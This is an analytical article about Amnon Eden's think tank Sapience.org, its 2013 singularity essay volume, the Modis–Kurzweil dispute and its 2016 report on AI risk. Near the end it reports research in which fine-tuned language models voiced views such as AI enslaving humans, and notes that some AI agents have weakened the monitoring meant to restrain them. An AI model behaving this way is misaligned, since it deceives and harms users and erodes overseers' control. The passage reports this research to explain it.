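# Sapience.org: Amnon H. Eden's think tank on artificial intelligence and disruptive technology

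## The think tank: its founding, mission, people and publications

Sapience.org is a small think tank that studies artificial intelligence (AI) and other computing technologies likely to disrupt economies and societies. Its principal scientist, the computer scientist Amnon H. Eden, dates its founding to 2015. It began as the Sapience Project, with a London address and a board of eight people, most of them academics. In its first report, published in 2016, the think tank argued that worries about AI deserve reasoned debate instead of ridicule. Nearly all the information about the organisation, including its history, comes from Eden's own web pages and reports.

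A shared interest in the technological singularity brought the think tank's members together. The singularity is a predicted point at which intelligence far beyond today's human level would change human affairs in ways nobody can forecast. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces the term to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke of a point "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The image comes from black holes. Just as nobody outside a black hole can see past its edge, nobody living before a singularity could foresee what follows it. Intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds, whether artificial or human-derived, is called superintelligence. One route to it is the intelligence explosion, an idea the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. A machine able to design better machines would produce a successor that is even better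 at designing them, and this self-reinforcing process would run fast. The other route is intelligence amplification (IA), which uses technology to raise human intelligence instead of building a separate artificial mind.

Eden's background is in software design. At Tel Aviv University he wrote a master's thesis (1994) on how a machine might learn everyday categories, such as birds and chairs, that have no precise definition, and then took a doctorate in software engineering (2000). He taught at the University of Essex from 2002 to 2015. Much of his research there concerned design patterns, which are reusable templates for building large programs. He and his students developed Codecharts, a diagram language with an exact logical meaning, so that a tool can check whether a Java program still matches its intended design. *Professor Amnon H. Eden*, a profile by the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit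 concerned with existential risks, also lists the Intension/Locality hypothesis. This hypothesis is a proposal for distinguishing software architecture from detailed design, partly by asking whether one can check a design rule in one part of a program without looking at the rest.

He also works in the philosophy of computer science. He co-wrote the first entry on the subject in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, and elsewhere set out three rival views of what a program is: a mathematical object, engineering data, or something on a par with a mental process. From 2017 to 2019 he was director of technology at a blockchain start-up, which partly explains why a think tank that grew out of work on superintelligence later published on cryptocurrencies.

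### Founding, names and mission

Eden left Essex the same year Sapience was founded. It is not entirely clear who founded the think tank. Eden calls himself the founder of a company, Moneta Sapiens Ltd, but only the principal scientist of Sapience, and he describes its start as a joint effort with leading thinkers on the history and philosophy of AI. Nobody, including Eden, seems to have explicitly called him its founder. It is still fair to infer that he was, since he wrote its first report alone and was the only board member who listed Sapience as an affiliation.

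Eden writes that the project's fellows had been studying the singularity since 2009, six years before the think tank existed. Their work began with conference tracks, followed by an essay collection published in 2013. He calls this period "almost a decade of research", though by 2016 it had lasted about seven years.

Eden's online list of publications reflects the think tank's change of name. *Artificial Intelligence*, one page of that list, has the 2016 report under "Sapience Project", the name on its cover. *Disruptive Technology*, apparently a later version of the same list, has it under "Sapience.org". The older page already counts one publication on cryptocurrencies, evidently the 2024 report, so Eden probably relabelled the 2016 report only after the 2024 one was out. He gives no date for the think tank's renaming.

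Eden's account of the organisation's purpose changed somewhat with its name. Its charter, as he printed it in 2016, was "to identify, extrapolate, and anticipate" the disruptive, lasting and possibly unintended effects of ever more intelligent computation on economy and society, and to circulate reports and strategies for mitigating them. He later described the think tank primarily as an adviser to policy makers and institutions on AI and similarly disruptive technologies, and offered his own expertise for strategic decisions. This is a change of emphasis, since the 2016 report was already intended for policy makers.

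No evidence has come to light that the advice affected policy, and Eden names no client, government inquiry or commissioned study. The outside uptake he reports is in software engineering. He says that a working group of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) invited him to present his locality criterion in November 2024, and that its draft standard on architecture now includes the criterion in two annexes.

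### The board of 2016

The 2016 report opens with a list of eight board members. The affiliations in the table are the ones Eden gave then.

| Member | Affiliation in 2016 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Vic Callaghan | University of Essex | Computer scientist; homes and buildings with embedded intelligence |
| B. Jack Copeland | University of Canterbury (New Zealand) | Philosopher and historian of computing; Alan Turing's work |
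| Amnon H. Eden | Sapience Project | Software design; philosophy of computer science |
| Jim Moor | Dartmouth College | Philosopher; computer ethics |
| David Pearce | BLTC Research | Transhumanist philosopher; biotechnology against suffering |
| Steve Phelps | King's College London | Computer scientist; simulated markets |
| Anders Sandberg | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford University | Global risks; human enhancement |
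| Tony Willson | Helmsman Services | From outside academia; Eden thanks Willson for encouragement |

Moor and Pearce worked most closely with Eden on this subject. Eden lists a 2009 conference paper with Moor, "Two Paradoxes of Transhumanism", and an overview of the singularity debate written with Moor, Pearce and the philosopher Eric Steinhart for the 2013 volume. Pearce was also strongly committed to the biological route. In the subtitle of *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), Pearce predicts that "organic robots", meaning human beings, will rewrite their own source code and bootstrap their way to superintelligence.

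Sandberg belonged to both groups. The World Economic Forum's *Anders Sandberg*, a short profile, lists research with the insurer Amlin on the systemic risks of risk modelling, alongside work on the ethics of enhancing the brain. The institute that employed Sandberg has since closed. Sandberg wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and called it "an epitaph". The table shows the board as it was in 2016, and the same eight people may no longer sit on one.

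The list was distinguished for an organisation with little visible funding. Eden describes the research behind the 2016 report as self-funded. He had raised money before, including a share in a grant of about $203,000 from the Software Engineering Institute in 2012–13, but that grant paid for a project on security patterns in software. He names no donor or grant for Sapience. Self-funding spares a think tank the suspicion that it writes what a sponsor wants to read, but it also limits what the think tank can produce, and Sapience's output has been small.

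### Two numbered reports, eight years apart

Eden lists just two publications with a Sapience report number. "The Singularity Controversy, Part I" (STR 2016-1) sorts the arguments about AI risk into sound ones and fallacies. Eden wrote "On the Utility Value of Currencies" (STR 2024-2) with Yaron Katzir and revised it in December 2024.

Eden introduced Part I as the first report in a series, but his list has no Part II and no STR 2024-1. That number may have belonged to the currency report before its revision, or to a paper that never came out.

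The price of a currency gives its worth in terms of something else, as when a bitcoin is priced in dollars, or a dollar in euros or groceries. In the currency report, Eden and Katzir (2024) propose that a currency also has a "utility value" of its own at each moment, which one can measure much as a physicist measures the temperature of a gas. They describe it figuratively as price "without prices". The term can be confusing because economists use "utility" for the satisfaction that people get from things, while utility value is supposedly independent of anyone's preferences.

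The method has two parts. The first is an abstract machine, a mathematical model with states and rules for changing from one to another. Here the state is the set of wallets, and it changes when coins move between them. The second part is a calculation that takes only data about the currency itself and returns a number. Cryptocurrencies suit this method because their ledgers are public. The theory is meant to hold for the US dollar too, but nobody has a comparable record of every dollar.

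For the calculation Eden and Katzir use entropy and "entropy-like" functions. In the form that the mathematician Claude Shannon gave it in 1948, entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If wallet $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of all coins, the entropy of the distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and the unit is the bit. Suppose a currency has four wallets with a quarter of the coins each. Someone who picks a coin at random and asks whose it is needs two yes-or-no questions to find out, and the entropy is 2 bits. Now let one wallet hold 97% of the coins and the other three 1% each. The answer is nearly certain in advance, and the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. These figures only illustrate Shannon's formula; they are not Eden and Katzir's own function, which also has to deal with the movement of coins.

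They tested the idea on the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin, Ethereum and Cardano, using daily data from mid-2018 to mid-2022. They report that their estimates had a 94% correlation with market capitalisation, which is the price of a coin times the number of coins in circulation. They also report that the utility values came close to the actual exchange rates between the three currencies, with a difference of Δ=0.23. The abstract does not define Δ. If it is an average relative error, the method would typically miss an exchange rate by about 23%, which is far too inaccurate for trading but would still be remarkable for a method that uses no price data.

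The 94% is the weaker of the two results, because quantities that share a trend correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. For example, an invented price of 10, 22, 30, 42 and 50 over five days has a correlation of 0.99 with an invented wallet count of 10, 18, 30, 38 and 50. Yet the price rises by 12, 8, 12 and 8 while the wallet count rises by 8, 12, 8 and 12, so one speeds up whenever the other slows down, and the correlation between their daily changes is −1. Cryptocurrencies boomed together in 2020 and 2021 and slumped together in 2022, and almost any measure of how busy their networks were would have risen in the boom. A high correlation does rule out that the estimates are noise, but it cannot show that they capture what sets the price. The correlation between changes would be a better test of that.

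Exchange rates are a harder test because a boom shared by both currencies largely cancels out. If bitcoin and ether (Ethereum's coin) both double in dollars, the rate between them doesn't change. The Δ should also be compared with a baseline, such as a guess that every rate stays at its average for the period. That guess might do well or badly over four years, and 0.23 is impressive only if the guess does clearly worse. A researcher who can pick among many entropy-like functions may also find one that fits three currencies by luck. The way to guard against this is to fix the function first, then test it on currencies and years that weren't used to choose it.

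Some evidence suggests that plain entropy would not be enough. *How centralized is decentralized?* (2022) applied Shannon's formula to the 30, 50 and 100 largest holders of various coins and tokens. After a coin's early period, its measures of concentration mostly fluctuated around a steady average. Bitcoin was a prime example, but its price did not follow this pattern. This does not refute Eden and Katzir, whose machine also covers the movement of coins, but it suggests that the spread of coins among the largest holders contributes little to the result.

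Wallets also don't correspond one-to-one with owners. One owner can split a fortune equally among four wallets and, by Shannon's formula, raise the entropy from 0 to 2 bits without making the currency more valuable. An exchange can hold the coins of a million customers in a few wallets. A sound measure would have to correct for both.

The deeper disagreement is over whether crypto has any intrinsic value to measure. Econlib's *crypto investment and intrinsic value*, a post on an economics site, grants that it has none and adds that "neither does paper money and neither does gold". On that view, a price records what people will give up for a thing, and it is a mistake to look for value inside the ledger. Like Eden and Katzir, *An entropy theory of value with reflections on the Arrow–Debreu model*, a refereed article, treats value as objective and logarithmic in form, and contrasts it with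 the subjective theory behind standard economics. But it roots value in physical realities and institutions, with scarcity and monopoly among the causes, while Eden and Katzir use only the currency's own data.

One can agree with Econlib and still accept the numbers. When a price rises, newcomers open wallets and existing holders sell to them, so the ledger reflects demand even though it records no prices. Utility value would then reflect the price rather than being an independent property. Days when utility value and price disagree could help decide between these readings. Prices should tend to move towards utility value afterwards if it is real and independent, but if it only reflects the price, the price should move first and the ledger should follow.

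## How Eden and colleagues brought believers and sceptics together

Eden chaired the two conference tracks that preceded the think tank, and was lead editor of the 2013 volume.

### The conference tracks of 2009 and 2010

Both tracks were titled "Technological Singularity and Acceleration Studies" and were part of the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Call for Papers* preserves Eden's invitation to the first, held in Barcelona in July 2009. Two of its eight topics concerned the Law of Accelerating Returns, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that information technology improves exponentially. The speakers included people from Dartmouth College and the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

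The Singularity Institute's researchers wanted to replace stories about the future with probabilities. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) presented a web application called The Uncertain Future. Users drew a probability curve for each of several questions, such as how much computation it would take to model a brain, or whether a nuclear war would disrupt research. The program combined the curves into a range of possible dates for human-level AI. Many users discovered that the future they thought most likely had less than half of the total probability. This can happen because a forecast that depends on four independent events, each with an 80% chance, has only a 41% chance of coming true.

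Carl Shulman, also of the Singularity Institute, spoke at Barcelona too, and compared AI with nuclear weapons. Some people wanted regulation to slow AI research until it was safe, and others replied that rivalry between states would defeat it, as it had often defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined where this analogy fails. Shulman (2011) listed three differences in a later paper, which the volume's editors posted on their blog but which didn't become a chapter. A small lead in AI research might become an enormous military advantage, the research would carry a high risk of catastrophic accidents, and compliance with a treaty would be harder to verify. States would therefore gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree.

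For the second track, in Munich in October 2010, Eden dropped the Law of Accelerating Returns as a topic and added safe and unsafe artificial general intelligence. In *Technological singularity and acceleration studies*, the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, said it expected a "more meaty" discussion than usual because Eden, the chair, was "a real computer scientist with a specialty in AI". Eden's main field, however, was software design.

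Eden later reported that none of the participants thought AI risks should be ignored. This is weak evidence, since people who thought the subject was nonsense had little reason to come. Supporters also recruited speakers. In *Singularity Call For Papers*, Shulman advertised the Munich track on the forum LessWrong, arguing that good papers could "legitimate and cultivate the field" and so reduce existential risk. Shulman added that the Singularity Institute might pay some speakers' travel costs.

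Eden's main conclusion from the two meetings was that nobody could settle the argument until its subject was clearer. Critics called the singularity speculative or pseudo-scientific, but the accounts they attacked differed on whether it would be an event or a period, and whether machines or enhanced humans would bring it about. In Munich, Eden (2010) asked the field five questions. What exactly does the singularity hypothesis claim? Could evidence refute it? Is the singularity a sudden break or a gradual process? What evidence suggests that one will come by 2050? What, if anything, is accelerating?

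### The design of the 2013 volume

Later that month Eden, Moor, Steinhart and the philosopher Johnny Søraker invited essays for a book. They teased both camps in the invitation, a copy of which appears in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Hypothesis*. They asked whether Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had deluded themselves, or whether the sceptics were guilty of short-sightedness and "carbon chauvinism", a prejudice in favour of biological minds. But the editors thought the subject deserved attention, and in *Motivation (David Chalmers)* (2010), a post on the book's blog, they quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's view that people should take the argument for a singularity seriously.

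They gave contributors fifteen questions, beginning with the five from Munich. Others concerned the conditions an intelligence explosion would need and what it would take to emulate a whole human brain. Eden, Moor and colleagues wrote in *Singularity Hypotheses* that the purpose was to turn the singularity into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". After an introduction, the book has nineteen essays in four parts, and short replies follow most of the essays.

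| Part | Subject | Essays | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Why artificial superintelligence is probable | 4 | 5 |
| II | Its dangers, and how to make it friendly | 5 | 4 |
| III | Posthuman superintelligence, including brain emulation | 4 | 3 |
| IV | Scepticism | 6 | 9 |

Two essays have no rebuttal, although Eden later wrote that one followed each essay. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox wrote the first, on how different artificial minds might be from human ones, and David Roden wrote the second, on posthumans. The sceptics had their own part of the book, but they also faced more replies per essay, with nine to their six essays and twelve to the other thirteen. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of the singularity, wrote three of the replies to the sceptics.

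The sceptics made different arguments. Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti, for example, accepted that intelligent machines were possible but expected research to slow down. In their view, each advance in understanding a mental process tends to reveal further processes that a machine would need, so the number of unsolved problems can grow even while researchers make progress on each one.

### Modis against Kurzweil

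The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis contributed the most direct attack, "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", which criticised Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil wrote one of the replies.

Modis argues that no natural growth stays exponential. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly at first, then more slowly as the grass runs out. Their number follows an S-curve, or logistic curve:

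$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1+e^{-a(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $M$ is the ceiling, $a$ sets the steepness, and $t_0$ is the midpoint, when the population is half of $M$. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When it reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, and Modis takes this as the point where the two become clearly distinguishable. The ceiling is then less than eight times the current level.

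Modis also looked at US oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years under the trend called Moore's law. Modis estimated that growth in these cases began to have a serious impact on society at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. That would leave at most a fourteenfold increase, too little for a singularity.

Modis already saw signs of saturation. An S-curve fitted the growth of the American economy better than an exponential did, and Moore's law was nearing its end. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within about ten years. That forecast was wrong. By the early 2020s, well over half of the people there were online. He also argued that societies restrain runaway trends without anyone planning it. From the mid-1920s, American road deaths stayed near 24 per 100,000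 people a year for decades, although the number of cars kept rising.

The two men even disagreed over the same data. Kurzweil's book includes a graph based on 302 turning points that Modis had collected. Modis had grouped them into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the sequencing of the human genome, which come ever closer together. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and that a milestone brought more change the sooner the next one followed. An exponential and an S-curve both fitted the result but gave very different forecasts. On the exponential, milestones would arrive in 2009 and 2015, then every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later. On the S-curve, the next two would come in 2033 and 2078.

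The exponential forecast was plainly wrong. The S-curve forecast may not have been much more accurate, since the AI advances of the 2020s are a strong candidate for a milestone well before 2033. But lists of milestones probably cannot support any forecast. Modis conceded that milestones might seem to crowd together only because people remember recent events better. Elsewhere in the book, Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher who thought an intelligence explosion likely within decades, raised the same doubt about his own list.

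Kurzweil replied that Modis had attacked a straw man. The Law of Accelerating Returns covers only information technology, he said, so road deaths and the size of the economy have no bearing on it. The number of internet users must level off because the number of people is limited, and he argued that the proper measure is how much data a dollar can move. Kurzweil agreed that each way of building computers follows an S-curve, but said that when one reaches its limit, engineers turn to another. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, integrated circuits followed, and three-dimensional chips would come next. Across these changes, he said, the calculations per second that a dollar buys had grown exponentially for more than a century. He accepted that physics sets a limit, but put it trillions of times higher than the current level.

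Software had improved as well. Kurzweil cited a production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of roughly 43,000.

Modis had anticipated the point about successive technologies. He argued that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Kurzweil called this irrelevant, but he also accepts that there is a final ceiling, so they disagree about how high it is.

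Modis's argument is weak here. If a trend still looks exponential, it has probably covered less than 13% of the way to its ceiling, so the ceiling is *at least* about eight times higher than the current level and could be a million times higher. To set a maximum, Modis must also claim that growth has no serious impact until it has covered about a tenth of its course. Computer chips are a counterexample. Computers already mattered a great deal to banks and offices in 1990, and at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip then grew about a thousandfold by 2010.

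Kurzweil's case also has a gap. Engineers have found a successor to each exhausted technology so far, but they may not find the next one. Kurzweil acknowledges that cheap calculation isn't the same as intelligence, and relies on reverse-engineering the brain to supply the rest. Vinge, who also replied to Modis, came closer to the central question by asking how much computation and what kind of software superhuman intelligence would take, and whether progress would get that far. Kurzweil's and Modis's curves don't show this. The book didn't take the matter further, because essayists had no chance to answer the replies.

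### How reviewers received it

The editors collected many reviews on their own blog, *Singularity Hypotheses*, where they also offered marketing information, so the selection probably leans favourable. Reviewers particularly liked the format. The philosopher Patrick Lin wrote that the replies "keep the discussion honest at each stop". Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing, was impressed that scepticism got a whole section instead of "a token chapter". But he found no discussion of whether the self-improvement needed for an intelligence explosion might be provably impossible, much as Turing proved that no program can tell whether any given program will ever stop.

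The sociologist Ted Goertzel, whose son Ben had co-written one of the essays, praised the "dialectical logic" of essay and reply. He thought it exposed weaknesses in the sceptics' arguments. Many of them, he wrote, "demolish straw men" by attacking Kurzweil's popular book while neglecting more careful work. The criticism is partly fair in Modis's case, since he wrote mainly about Kurzweil, but Kurzweil was an important target.

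David Wood, who chaired the discussion group London Futurists, welcomed *Singularity Hypotheses* but complained that its contributors were often "speaking right past each other". Modis and Kurzweil, for example, spent much of their exchange arguing over whether road deaths were relevant. The editors posted Wood's complaint in full, but his review appears without it on the publisher's page for the book.

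Harold Linstone, editor of the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, disagreed and thought the exchange showed the value of the format. Modis had been on that journal's editorial board. Linstone's one complaint was that the book neglected some of the most incisive writing on the subject, such as a paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas on how many singularities are near. The computer scientist Terry Winograd also recommended the book, but found the arguments on either side less interesting than the fact that so many serious people cared about them.

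### A second volume and later events

Eden and Pearce presented the book to London Futurists on 11 May 2013. According to *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a blog post by someone in the audience, Eden spoke mostly about machines and Pearce about enhancing human intelligence.

A week later the editors invited essays for a second volume, with the working title *The Technological Singularity: A Pragmatic Perspective*. They wanted work on the consequences of a singularity and the paths to it, and especially welcomed economics, history and politics. A LessWrong reader had complained in 2010 that the Munich call left out economics and politics.

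No book seems to have appeared under that title. The likeliest successor is *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*, which Springer published in the same series in 2017. Its theme is close to that of the 2013 call, and two of its editors, James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, had written for the first volume. The other editors were Vic Callaghan, who was on Sapience's 2016 board, and Stuart Armstrong. Eden was not an editor, and it is unclear whether the book grew out of his call.

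In November 2015, the year the think tank began, Eden lectured at the Hebrew University on AI's disruptive potential. He started with stock-trading programs, which were already in use, then discussed autonomous military robots and the effect on jobs. He ended with superintelligence as one of the possible irreversible consequences. The lecture's range was closer to the think tank's charter than to the book.

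Eden returned to London Futurists in May 2016, a few months after the think tank's first report, though the organisers billed him as the book's lead editor. His topics included the "war over killer robots", the difference between AI and IA, and "perennial fallacies", all of which feature in the report. Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, joined him on stage. Bishop has long argued that running a program cannot by itself give a computer understanding or consciousness. The published summary of the meeting includes none of his remarks, so it is not known whether he made that case there.

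## Is the debate on AI risk legitimate? The 2016 report and its opponents

When the 2013 volume came out, the singularity was "(barely) a fringe academic topic", as Eden wrote when he announced the think tank's first report. Three years later it was widely covered in magazines and tabloids. He wrote the report to inform policy makers about the arguments for and against worrying, but in Part I he mostly refutes people who dismiss AI risk as unworthy of discussion. He thinks the issues are too important to leave to academics and experts, or to "pundits, amateurs, and opinionated philistines".

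To show that a debate is legitimate, Eden needs to show only that the worry is coherent and that its probability isn't negligible, not that a catastrophe is likely.

### The luddite charge

Eden complained that an American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites" and "innovation killers". He didn't name it, but it was evidently the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which gave an annual Luddite Award, named after the English workers who smashed mechanical looms in the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) nominated ten "innovation killers" for that year's award, including "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse and campaigners for a ban on killer robots. The AI "alarmists" won with 27% of a public vote.

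ITIF had a better argument than Eden's summary suggests. Living standards depend on new technology, and frightening talk "spooks policymakers and the public" (ITIF, 2016), which erodes support for research. Delaying a useful technology also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of an accident. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, denied that Musk and Hawking were personally Luddites and acknowledged Musk's investment in making AI safe.

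But this argument doesn't address whether the danger is real. If it is, people should hear about it even if research funding suffers. ITIF offered little against the danger itself beyond the label "sci-fi doomsday scenarios". Its fear about funding also proved wrong. Investment in AI rose enormously over the next decade while the warnings multiplied, and Musk and others had founded OpenAI a month before the award partly because they feared where AI might lead. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, a post on a computing magazine's blog, called the awards "dumb".

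Atkinson did have a fair complaint about language. Musk had spoken of "summoning the demon", an image much closer to the film villains Eden wanted to remove from the debate than to the scholarly case for concern.

### The charge of religious belief

Eden acknowledged that many critics consider the singularity a religious idea, and cited two essays from the 2013 volume, but he didn't answer either of them.

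Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made the more exact charge in *Singularity Hypotheses*. They asked what could justify belief in an event that is momentous, unseen and remote in time. They allowed three possible bases: valid argument from premises that are at least probable, direct observation, and faith without adequate evidence, which philosophers call fideism. Then they examined Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in the form Chalmers gave it:

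1. People will create AI at the human level.
2. If there is AI at the human level, it will create AI above that level.
3. If there is AI above the human level, it will create superintelligence.

The argument is valid, so its soundness depends on its premises. The essayists denied that the first premise was certain, because one can suppose without contradiction that human minds do something no ordinary computer can. They also denied that observation supported it. As of 2012, they wrote, a sharp toddler could converse far better than any machine, and no machine could write the simple programs that beginners learn to write. They doubted that the premise was even probable, and complained that nobody had explained how the next level of intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They concluded that the singularity might still happen, but that belief in it was faith.

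Vinge replied that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that planners must consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. As a minimal account of the missing difference, he proposed a program that can pass for human in conversation and runs much faster than a human thinks. In a second reply, Michael Anissimov objected that cognitive science gives no reason to think brains do more than ordinary computation. In a review on the editors' blog, *Singularity Hypotheses*, Ted Goertzel thought the sceptics were the more "fideistic" side, but found them most convincing on timing.

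The observational part of the charge is weaker now than it was in 2012. Language models converse fluently and write programs far beyond the level of an introductory course, which gives the first premise much better support by the essayists' own standard. Their demand for a probable argument still has some force, since a 70% chance at each of the three steps gives the conclusion only a 34% chance. But a city doesn't need to believe that a flood is coming before it builds a barrier. A one-in-three chance would be ample reason, and a much smaller one might be enough. The essayists set aside this kind of reasoning in a footnote on Pascal's Wager, but it matters most for Eden's case.

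The other essay, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, is about immortality more than intelligence. It criticizes writers such as Kurzweil who expect people to live on as software. Their "techno-supernaturalism" replaces the soul with a program and resurrection with simulation. It rests on the idea that a person is a pattern of information, which leads to a paradox. If a machine makes two perfect copies of someone's mind, and each copy is the original person, then the copies must be the same person as each other, even though they can sit in separate rooms and disagree. Kurzweil concedes that a copy made while he is alive would not be him, but he keeps the theory. Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's description of faith as believing what appears to our understanding to be false.

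This is a serious objection to uploading, but it has almost no bearing on whether a machine could be dangerous. Proudfoot says that the singularity's appeal as a remedy for the fear of death does not falsify it. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the belief in transcendently intelligent computers to Judaeo-Christian ideas about the apocalypse. Those origins may explain why the belief spread, but they don't make it false, just as Kepler's religious motives don't count against his laws of planetary motion.

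### A definition in three parts

Eden answered the charge that the term "singularity" has too many meanings to be meaningful. He argued that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of the century fit the formula singularity = acceleration + discontinuity + superintelligence. In these accounts, some quantity grows at an accelerating rate, people cannot foresee events beyond a turning point, and minds emerge for which ordinary measures of intelligence are meaningless.

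| | Acceleration | Superintelligence | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines' ability to design better machines | An "ultraintelligent machine" | Human intelligence is "left far behind" |
| Kurzweil | Calculations per second per dollar | Humans merged with their technology | A "rupture" in human history around 2045 |
| Chaisson | Energy flow per unit of mass | Systems more complex than humanity | None: one milestone among many |

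These are separate claims, and acceleration does not imply a discontinuity. A quantity that grows exponentially,

$$x(t)=x_0e^{rt}$$

rises by the same percentage every year and never becomes infinite, so no date on the curve is special. Growth that feeds on itself more strongly behaves differently. If the rate of growth is proportional to the square of the quantity, $dx/dt=kx^2$, then

$$x(t)=\frac{x_0}{1-kx_0t}$$

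and this becomes infinite at $t=1/(kx_0)$. Good's explosion could follow a similar course. If the first redesign of a machine takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many redesigns fit into two years. Physical limits would stop a real machine well short of infinity, but it might improve enormously first. Kurzweil's exponential curves contain no such date, so he needs a further reason to expect a rupture, for instance that passing the human level changes who does the inventing.

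Eden uses "discontinuity" mainly to mean a limit on foresight, not a feature of a graph. This is a problem for the rest of his case, because if nobody can predict what follows the turning point, he cannot know that it will be indifferent machines. He would do better to say that prediction becomes much harder after that point, and that some possible outcomes are terrible.

### Chaisson's energy argument

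Eden considered the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson's theory a "powerful counterargument". Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, proposes to measure the complexity of anything from a galaxy to a laptop by its energy rate density, the power flowing through it divided by its mass:

$$\Phi_m=\frac{P}{m}$$

The Sun gives off a vast amount of power but has a vast mass, so it scores very low.

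| System | Approximate energy rate density (watts per kilogram) |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop | 28 |
| F-35 fighter aircraft | 8,200 |

The highest values have risen ever faster over nearly 14 billion years, and those of machines are now rising faster than those of human societies. Chaisson concludes that a technological singularity is near, in the sense of an evolutionary milestone. But the formation of stars and the origins of life and language were also milestones, and he finds no evidence that the next one will matter more.

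Eden took Chaisson to accept acceleration and superintelligence and to reject only discontinuity. He was right about acceleration, although Chaisson notes, in the chapter and again in *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015), that the rise within a single type of system often tapers off. Eden's reading is more doubtful on superintelligence. Chaisson warns that his measure is "not necessarily" one of intelligence, and a fighter jet scores more than 500 times as high as a brain without being 500 times as intelligent. The measure may not even capture complexity, since an old 60-watt light bulb weighing 30 grams scores 2,000 watts per kilogram, over a hundred times as much as a human brain.

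Chaisson's denial of discontinuity is also little reassurance. Human extinction could be a minor event in the history of galaxies and still be the most important one possible for a government. He allows that the singularity may threaten beings on Earth, and says his data cannot show whether machines will displace people.

Eden's definition makes it easy to see where Chaisson disagrees with Kurzweil, but not which of them is right. It is also partly circular. The claim that all careful accounts share three features has a counterexample in Chaisson's account, which is careful and predicts something he calls a technological singularity, unless Eden excludes it for lacking one of those features. The definition is still useful because anyone can now ask a critic who calls the singularity nonsense which of the three parts they mean.

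### Indifference and malevolence

Eden distinguishes machines that hate people from machines that don't care about them. He says serious writers fear that a superintelligence would treat people as people treat animals, and that they reject the robot uprising of the *Terminator* films. Farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because customers like bacon, and road builders destroy anthills without a thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard example is a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, though neither it nor its programmers mean any harm.

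A machine designed to help people could also be dangerous if it overlooked some of what they value. Eden imagines one that concludes humanity would be best off on hallucinogenic drugs, because it accounts for people's desire to be happy but not their desire to be free.

All this is a good reply to critics who attack film plots. Eden is less convincing when he predicts that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent superintelligent beings will be to us. He bases this on how humans treat animals, which is the anthropomorphism he warns against, and humans have also passed laws against cruelty to animals. The paperclip argument doesn't depend on this prediction, because an AI with almost any goal would benefit from more resources, including some that people are using.

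His other weak step is an appeal to Occam's razor. He argues that malice, empathy and a desire for autonomy are human traits, so "we can safely ignore" the idea that machines will develop them spontaneously. This is reasonable for a machine whose builders write its goals as a formula. But developers now train language models to predict the next words in enormous amounts of human writing. A model that can predict the next words of a jealous character must represent jealousy in some way. Nobody has to program such traits in, because they are already in the training text.

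In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it about unrelated subjects. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the apparent ill intent mattered, not just the code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) traced much of the behaviour to an internal "toxic persona" feature, which was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

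These experiments don't show that a model feels hatred, but a machine that acts like a villain could do harm without feeling anything. So Eden's inference fails for the kind of AI that companies actually built. This is partly good news, since models can also learn courtesy and concern for others from human writing, which makes total indifference less likely. Indifference is still a worry, because some AI agents have weakened the monitoring meant to restrain them while pursuing ordinary tasks.

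### Nuclear energy and Asilomar

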